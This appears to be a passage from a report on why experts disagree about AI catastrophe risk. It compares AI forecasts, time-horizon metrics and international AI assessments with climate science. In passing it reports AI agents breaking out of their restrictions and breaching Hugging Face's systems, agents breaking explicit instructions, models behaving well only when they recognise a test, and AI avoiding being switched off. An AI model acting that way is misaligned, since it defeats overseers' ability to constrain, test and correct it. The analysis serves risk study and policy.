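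The gap grows this large only if the second expert differs from Carlsmith in the same direction at all four steps. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, that would happen one time in eight. But people's views on these questions are correlated. Field found that experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others overstated the risk.

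Errors in estimates of climate feedbacks are less of a problem, because scientists add the feedbacks together and an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of another. The temperature record also limits the total, but nothing comparable limits the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities.

A common objection to Carlsmith's method is that long chains produce totals that are too low, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100% and because a catastrophe might come about in a way the chain leaves out. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. But the chain is still useful for finding disagreements. If two experts give totals of 5% and 0.3%, comparing their estimates for each premise shows where they differ, which the totals alone don't. If they differ over the third premise, for example, they can discuss how hard alignment is.

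### What people will do

Several of Carlsmith's premises depend partly on human choices. For example, how much harm a power-seeking system does depends on who deploys it and how quickly others respond. Climate scientists keep such choices in separate scenarios, but a single probability of AI catastrophe includes them. Two people could therefore agree on every technical question but give different probabilities because one trusts governments more.

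The Delphi experts' two sets of answers partly separate AI's dangers from people's response to them, but Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but, unlike emissions scenarios, leave forecasters to guess what people will do. Some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

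Even so, conditional questions let researchers measure the sources of disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast US economic growth and to give probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists also gave the 10th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts, overall and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers could split the total variance into four parts.

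| Source of variance in forecasts of growth by 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% |

The total standard deviation was 1.49 percentage points of annual growth. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 16.1% of the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Disagreement about which scenario will occur is equivalent to less than 0.1 points. Economists who agreed on how capable AI would become would therefore still disagree almost as much about its effect on growth.

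The split probably understates the importance of the scenario, because Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Any disagreement over which of those two will happen therefore counts as disagreement within a scenario. They also left out between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers on each question because the forecasts were inconsistent. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that people disagree mainly about AI, not about economics. The scenario also made a larger proportional difference to forecasts of catastrophe than to forecasts of growth. The expert panel's median estimate for mass deaths by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, while the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 rose only from 2.0% to 3.3%.

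If the finding also applies to catastrophe, better forecasts of AI capabilities would not be enough to settle experts' disagreement about risk. Experts would also need to agree on how capable AI would affect the world.

### Time horizon as a stand-in for climate sensitivity

AI experts might do better to estimate something measurable. The most popular candidate is an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has called the underlying benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

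METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, first measures how long skilled professionals take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

The natural counterpart of ECS would be the doubling time of this horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates it at 196 days from 2019 to 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. In a year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours at the newer rate and about 98 hours at the older one.

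A quantity that changes this much is not a constant of nature. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow again once a training method that developers have been scaling up quickly takes up a large share of their computing budgets. Equilibrium climate sensitivity may also vary somewhat with the state of the climate, but climate scientists have a theory of why, and the variation does not depend on how much companies invest.

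Still, a great advantage of time horizons is that forecasts of them can be proved wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast a stricter version, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, so anyone who had forecast slow progress had evidence against that forecast within weeks.

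By contrast, the panel's question about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is about when more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists, so the panellists are forecasting an opinion. In 2025 the institute asked a similar question, about what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, and mistakenly reported the average answer as the scenario's probability. If everyone is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will choose it is zero. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the error, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

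Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, which is that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps. (He is not the Nicholas Lewis who argues for a low climate sensitivity.) A rise from 10 to 11 °C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 21 °C. If time horizon were such a scale for AI capability, he points out, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

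Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks in an index that rises in nearly a straight line over the same years in which time horizons grew exponentially. Its formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. But those distances depend on the curve Epoch AI chose, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores as well. Experts can therefore agree on which model is better without being able to say by how much.

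His argument is strong against claims about AI capability in general but weaker against the time horizon itself, because "completes 27-hour tasks half the time" has a clear meaning whether or not the scale has equal steps. The tasks are narrower than most work, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours.

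The bigger problem is that AI risk experts have no shared theory linking a 270-hour horizon to a number of deaths, whereas Nicholas Lewis and James Hansen share a theory linking forcing to temperature. Given the same horizon, a worried expert may see a system that could escape control, while a sceptic may see a better programmer working under supervision. Measuring horizons may do little to settle this, since participants in the adversarial collaboration expected even direct evidence that AI could survive and copy itself to close only a twentieth of the gap between them.

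### The speed-up of AI research, and the rate of instruction-breaking

Among the candidates for a shared quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research has the most developed theory. It resembles a climate feedback because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

In a simple model, each doubling of capability speeds up research by a factor of s, and the next doubling needs d times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months and d is 1.5. If s is 2, progress accelerates, and the next three doublings take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. If s is 1.25, progress slows, and they take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. Two experts with fairly similar values of s would therefore expect very different futures, much as a modest difference in feedbacks produces a large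 difference in ECS.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict years of progress compressed into months. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* now provides some evidence of the effect's size. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, though Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Climate scientists can check one another's satellite records, but a whole field can't easily share a quantity that depends on confidential data from a few companies.

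This theory also covers only capability. Experts could use it to estimate how soon very capable AI might arrive, but they would still disagree about what happens next.

The rate at which AI agents break instructions is more directly related to the danger. Researchers could define it as the share of runs on a fixed set of tasks in which an agent does something it was explicitly told not to do. They could then plot this rate against time horizon. If the rate rose with capability, that would support the worried experts. The sceptics could accept the measurement because it does not depend on whether the agent has goals.

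The rate at which AI agents break instructions would not be a physical constant. Developers can lower it through training, or train models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The rate also depends on the tasks, since an agent with no reason to break a rule rarely will. A falling rate does not necessarily mean less harm. If agents break instructions in 1% of a million runs, there are 10,000 violations. If the rate falls to 0.1% while use grows to 100 million runs, there are 100,000. To estimate harm from the number of violations, experts would have to estimate how many get past the safeguards and how bad the worst ones are, and the worst ones may be unlike any recorded so far.

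The rate at which agents break instructions seems the best of these quantities for experts to estimate first. Measuring it would extend a finding they already accept and separate what agents attempt from what safeguards allow. People who disagree about catastrophe could still make competing forecasts of it.

### Why the experts disagree

Field's explanation is that many AI researchers don't know the arguments about safety. He emailed a survey to academics, engineers and safety researchers, and 111 of them, about 10%, responded. Of these, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Among respondents who knew the safety research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving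 AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The pattern is real but weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave his respondents a short passage to read, their views barely changed. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence against his explanation, since their views changed little after they spent a median of 80 hours on the subject.

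Field also found two clusters of belief, which he calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar divide. The sceptics in their study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Both starting points are reasonable, but they make different evidence seem relevant.

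The two groups were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of severe harms, such as a collapse in population or in human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Part of the dispute about this century is therefore about how quickly such harms could happen.

A third explanation is that the field is young. Climate scientists had more than 80 years between Arrhenius's first calculations and the range that Charney's committee published, while AI researchers have studied general-purpose models for only a few years. Age alone does not produce agreement, as the economists' forecasts show. But the field's youth and the experts' worldviews are probably parts of the same explanation. Scientists with different temperaments still have to fit the same data when their field has a tested theory, but without one they rely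 on their general views of the world.

Field's respondents also agreed on some points. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, and only 17% thought safety work often wasted time. The respondents chose to answer a survey about safety, so the profession as a whole may be less concerned.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

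Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. The estimates therefore rest on subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing it as a number makes it look more exact than it is.

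They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions qualifies anyone to estimate tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.01%, and none of the disasters happens. The first forecaster's estimates implied a 61% chance of that result, and the second's implied 99.5%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.6, so no realistic track record can show which of them to trust about extinction.

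The usual reply is that governments have to act anyway, and that any decision implies some view of the odds. A minister who refuses to spend money on preventing a catastrophe is treating it as improbable, and others can at least challenge that view if it is stated as a number. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) argues that likelihoods are useful whenever people must decide under uncertainty and can update them as information arrives. The second condition is harder to meet for an AI catastrophe, because little of the information arriving by 2030 is expected to change anyone's estimate.

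The Delphi study illustrates the danger that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise belief, not real-world frequencies, and that 10% is only a convenient level for comparison. They then argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. That argument depends on the figures being roughly accurate, which a summary of belief need not be.

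Governments may not need much accuracy for some decisions. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the precaution costs $1 billion, it is worth paying for when the chance of disaster is above 0.02%, and both groups in the adversarial collaboration gave a higher chance than that to something far worse. If it costs $100 billion, the chance must be above 2%, and the two groups would disagree about whether it is worth paying for. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can use this calculation to justify almost any cost, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor also point out. It works best for harms of a believable size and for measures that are useful anyway, such as better cybersecurity. A government could adopt those measures without deciding whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth, but it could not justify halting AI development in the same way.

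## How international AI assessments record agreement and disagreement

Two groups of scientists now write joint assessments of AI for governments, so governments don't have to rely on surveys of individual experts. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Like the IPCC, both aim to inform policy without prescribing it, but they follow different procedures and neither has adopted the IPCC's scales for grading certainty.

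### Who writes, reviews and approves the reports

After the Bletchley summit, the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the safety report, and he leads a team of more than 30 writers. Bengio and colleagues write that specialists first comment on early drafts. The combined draft then goes for review to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. In 2026 the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which develop systems that the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to act on, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

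The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years. They serve as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel had full discretion over its preliminary report, which the members wrote within three months of their first meeting in March 2026. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. By comparison, the IPCC gives outside experts eight weeks just to comment on a first draft. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its later reports.

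| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Scientists whom a bureau selects | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Outside review | Experts first, then experts and governments | Specialists first, then government nominees, researchers, companies and civil society | Wider consultation planned after the preliminary report |
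| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to eight years | Roughly yearly, so far in January 2025 and February 2026 | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Scope | Climate change | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks of AI outside the military |
| Defined terms for certainty | Confidence and likelihood scales | None | None |

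Governments can't delete a sentence from either AI report, but a minister who dislikes a finding can more easily dismiss it as the opinion of some scientists.

The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so its members cannot assess autonomous weapons, for example. They interpret the limit as also excluding military misuse of chemistry and biology. They can therefore consider whether AI would help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but not whether it would help an army make one. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope in 2026, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

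### Likely, plausible and may

When an assessment doesn't define words like "likely", readers have to guess how sure the authors are. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, but here it could mean 55% or 95%. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Both the worried experts and the sceptics in the 2023 debate could accept that sentence, although their risk estimates differed by a factor of about 170.

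The assessments are also vague about who agrees with what. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. That is reasonable for 40 people from different disciplines, but the phrase could describe very different situations. Suppose a report has 20 findings and two of the 40 members reject each one, so every finding has 95% support. If a different pair objects each time, every member rejects something. If the same pair objects each time, the other 38 accept the entire report. The members could also be almost unanimous on 19 findings and evenly split on the last, which might be the one governments care about most.

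The UN panel is clearer about what it doesn't know. Its report lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how much AI increases the risk of deliberately caused pandemics
- AI's use of energy, water and other resources
- the effects of the global supply chain behind AI
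- whether existing rules and other governance measures work
- how effects on individual users add up to effects on society

The panel's list omits loss of control, although experts disagree about this risk more than any other and a reader looking for open questions would expect to find it there. The panel offers the list as examples, so the omission does not mean that its members consider the question settled. Bengio and colleagues are more systematic and describe the gaps in the evidence for each risk, including loss of control.

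### Two definitions of loss of control

The two groups define loss of control differently. For Bengio and colleagues, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition in its September 2026 brief, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, people stopped them, so the breach does not meet the first definition. It arguably meets the second, because the agents got around the restrictions meant to constrain them. A probability estimated under one definition therefore can't be used for the other. Bengio leads both groups, so a shared definition should be one of the easier improvements.

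Neither group gives a probability. Bengio and colleagues divide the question into three parts: what AI systems are capable of, whether they tend to use those capabilities against people's intentions, and where people deploy the systems. They conclude that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remain uncertain.

The UN brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, reports that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while "others dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate is available. Tucker and colleagues object that this apparently neutral wording is used to justify concern about a contested catastrophe, when corporate liability would already be enough reason to act. They are right that governments can hold companies liable without settling the odds of extinction. But the General Assembly asked the panel for a scientific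 assessment of AI's risks, which could hardly leave out the field's largest disagreement.

A better criticism is that the sentence omits how many experts hold each view, what probability they would call "plausible", and which step in the argument they dispute. The IPCC's 2013 range for climate sensitivity was more informative, even without a best estimate.

### Scenarios and forecasts in the safety report

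Bengio and colleagues come closest to the IPCC's methods when they discuss what AI might be able to do by 2030. They use four scenarios they developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable without much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
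| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can carry out longer tasks | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Able to do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD paper describes all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities. The IPCC doesn't give probabilities for its emissions scenarios either, but those describe human choices, while the OECD's combine choices with technical facts. For instance, progress could stall because investors withdraw their money or because current training methods reach a limit, so two experts could expect the same scenario for unrelated reasons. To separate these causes, as Hawkins and Sutton did for climate projections, the OECD could specify a level of company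 spending on computing and ask experts what capabilities it would produce.

The safety report also includes numerical forecasts. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasts show who disagrees, by how much, and which development would bring the two groups closer together.

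### Three AI findings on the IPCC's scales

The following table is an illustration of how the IPCC's system might apply to AI. No assessment body has approved these ratings.

| | AI assists real cyberattacks | AI progress becomes three times as fast | AI causes a severe loss of control by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Robust | Limited | Limited |
| Agreement | High | Medium | Low |
| Confidence | Very high | Low | Blank |
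| Likelihood | Not needed, because it has happened | Unlikely (0–33%) | Blank |
| Size of the effect | Blank, because nobody knows how many attacks AI has added | Six years of progress in two | Blank, because experts have no agreed measure |
| Assumed human choices | Not needed | Blank | Blank |

Written out as sentences, the findings would be:

1. General-purpose AI already assists real cyberattacks (*very high confidence*).
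2. It is *unlikely* (0–33%) that the next few years will include a two-year period with as much AI progress as 2018–2024 (*low confidence*).
3. It is not known whether AI will cause a severe loss of control by 2050 (*limited evidence, low agreement*).

The first finding is useful even though it doesn't include how much difference AI makes. Governments can act on the fact that criminals use AI while researchers try to measure the effect.

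For the second, the forecasts of 8% and 20% would both count as "unlikely", but only the 8% forecast would also count as "very unlikely". The rating depends on a pilot study, and IPCC authors would hesitate to assign a likelihood to a finding in which they had low confidence. They would also have to replace "the next few years" with a date and choose a measure of progress. The forecasts may already be out of date, since they predate METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

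The third has no confidence level because the IPCC doesn't assign one when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Experts have published probabilities for similar outcomes, but using a survey average as the likelihood would suggest that the assessment team had weighed the evidence and reached that number itself.

The last row might be the easiest to improve. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the danger: whether it works with critical systems, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Authors could build standard scenarios from these. In one, companies might keep AI agents away from power grids and require human approval for payments. In another, they might give agents access to power grids and let them make payments without approval. Experts could then give an estimate for each scenario, and any remaining differences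 would be less likely to come from their opinions of companies and governments.

### Evidence that companies control

The companies that build AI hold much of the evidence about it. According to the UN panel, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. These companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

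Selective reporting by companies limits how highly an assessment can grade its evidence. If every company prefers to publish cases in which it caught the attacker, ten company reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks are not ten independent observations, because they all omit the attacks that companies failed to catch.

For its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used both companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR, which is better than relying on OpenAI alone. The panel's July report suggests independent testing, which already exists for medicines and aircraft, as a more general remedy. It also points to public incident databases and to EU rules that will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Incident reports would help most in estimating how often agents break instructions, although researchers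 would also need to know how many times the agents ran without a problem.

Company reviewers can correct technical errors that outsiders would miss, but they have an interest in how the report describes their products. The authors could publish the companies' comments with their own replies, as the IPCC does with its reviews, so readers could judge whether the companies had influenced the wording.

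### Findings that expire

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. They reported that experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 75% accuracy by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In July the UN panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88%. The two figures may cover somewhat different problems, but the forecast already looked too cautious.

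Estimates of how quickly AI's time horizon doubles have also changed. The February report gave about seven months, the UN panel gave four to seven months in July, and METR reported about 3.6 months in November. Charney's range for climate sensitivity, by contrast, was still in use 34 years later.

The February report also described AI agents as unable to operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. OpenAI's agents began breaking out of their restrictions in May. People stopped them, so this does not refute the statement, but a minister who read only that report in June would have had a poor idea of what such agents could already do.

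Both groups have tried to publish faster. Two shorter updates to the safety report came out in late 2025, between its full editions. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. In the meantime, its members can write briefs on urgent topics and post corrected versions. They also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a UN transcript of a briefing by its president, Annalena Baerbock.

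*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford, recommended that each of the panel's working groups publish a report and then an update six months later, with special reports whenever a topic required one. The groups would release preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them.

Faster publication leaves less time for review, but authors could reduce this problem by giving some kinds of findings more review than others. They could update benchmark scores every month with little review, because anyone can check them. Explanations of why models break instructions change more slowly, and a few months of outside criticism would probably improve them.

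### The panel's independence

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would give every country "rigorous, independent scientific insight" regardless of its technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). The American delegation considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

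Neither AI assessment has the support of the US government, whose backing would matter most because it has authority over most of the leading AI companies. The government opposed the panel from the start, although two of the panel's 40 members are American. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers to the safety report.

Other critics doubt the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, examines the panel's rules in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC's member governments decide its procedures, including its conflict-of-interest policy. The resolution that created the AI panel included no process for deciding such rules, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

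Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the report names its donors but not the amounts they gave. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The article also raises the questions of how members settle the text when they disagree and whether governments can filter it. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

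The UN had already answered part of this in its press release of 21 September, four days before Ahmed's article, which stated that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel's July report also says that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These rules protect the text from governments and UN officials, but they would not reveal a member's financial connection to an AI company. A public register of members' interests and donors' payments would reveal such connections. Readers could then check whether members with ties to a company had written the passages about it, although this would not prove that the ties had affected any finding.

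### A conference as a source of consensus

In a 2025 position paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani argued that researchers produce evidence and assessments like these summarise it, but no body has the task of forming a consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading annual conference on machine learning, take on this task, starting with pilot projects that draw on the IPCC's experience. He considered and rejected the objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not the conference's business.

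One advantage of the proposal is that NeurIPS attracts thousands of researchers who never chose to work on safety, so their agreement would carry more weight than that of safety researchers alone. The conference could also ask a large sample of researchers whether they accept exact statements such as the four candidates for an agreed core, which nobody has yet done.

NeurIPS seems better suited to the findings about what AI systems can do and whether they break instructions than to estimates of harm. Machine-learning researchers lack expertise on many of the possible harms, and many of them work for the companies whose products they would be judging.

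### Agreement on research priorities

Experts have already formally agreed on what to study. Singapore's government brought AI safety researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out the research problems the participants consider most important. It updates the 2025 version to reflect the spread of more capable AI agents and growing misuse.

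The first version grouped the problems into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and one who puts it at 0.1% can both want better ways to test whether an agent will follow instructions, so the document does not show that its supporters agree on how dangerous AI is.

The agreement could still guide research that narrows the dispute, like the climate scientists' agreement on which measurements they needed. To do so, it would need to link each research problem to a disputed finding and specify which results would support each side. A list of priorities without those links may lead to more research but not bring the experts closer together.

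### Whether it is too early to seek consensus

The main argument for writing down a consensus early is that governments are making decisions about AI now, and scientists' advice may come too late to use if they wait until the evidence is complete. An early statement can also be modest, as the IPCC's was in 1990, and later authors can revise it.

The argument against early agreement is that it can stop scientists from exploring ideas that turn out to be right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a medical example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that the idea was correct. Zollman then modelled scientists who choose between two methods and learn from one another's results.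 When they shared everything quickly, a run of misleading results could persuade all of them to abandon the better method, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. Groups did better if some members kept working on the unpopular method for a while.

AI research has some of the features that make this a concern. The evidence is recent, experts are still proposing rival explanations for why models misbehave, and Bengio leads both international assessments. If most researchers accepted one explanation of misalignment too soon, they might neglect experiments that would test the others.

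Compromise wording can also hide a dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI describes systems that learn and act but avoids mentioning the people who build them. He thinks this attempt at neutrality had a political result, because policymakers who copy the definition may overlook the developers' responsibility. His criticism of the definition is fair, but less so when applied to the whole report, where the panel also explains that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

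In a 2010 *Nature* article, *Keep it complex*, the policy researcher Andy Stirling advised experts to explain how different assumptions lead to different conclusions when knowledge is uncertain, rather than simplify their advice into a single answer. One group of AI experts might write that existing cybersecurity practices can contain agents if the agents remain dependent on human help, and another that those practices will fail if agents learn to hide their plans. Governments could then watch for signs of which assumption was true.

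The danger of early consensus depends on what the experts are asked to agree on. They can agree that models sometimes break instructions without agreeing on why. Agreeing on a single probability of catastrophe would be much more dangerous, because it would hide the disagreement that researchers most need to investigate. Even a list of research priorities carries some risk, since funders may neglect whatever is not on it.

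The UN panel could also record dissent by holding an anonymous vote of its 40 members on each main finding and printing the result beside that finding, with the dissenters' reasons.
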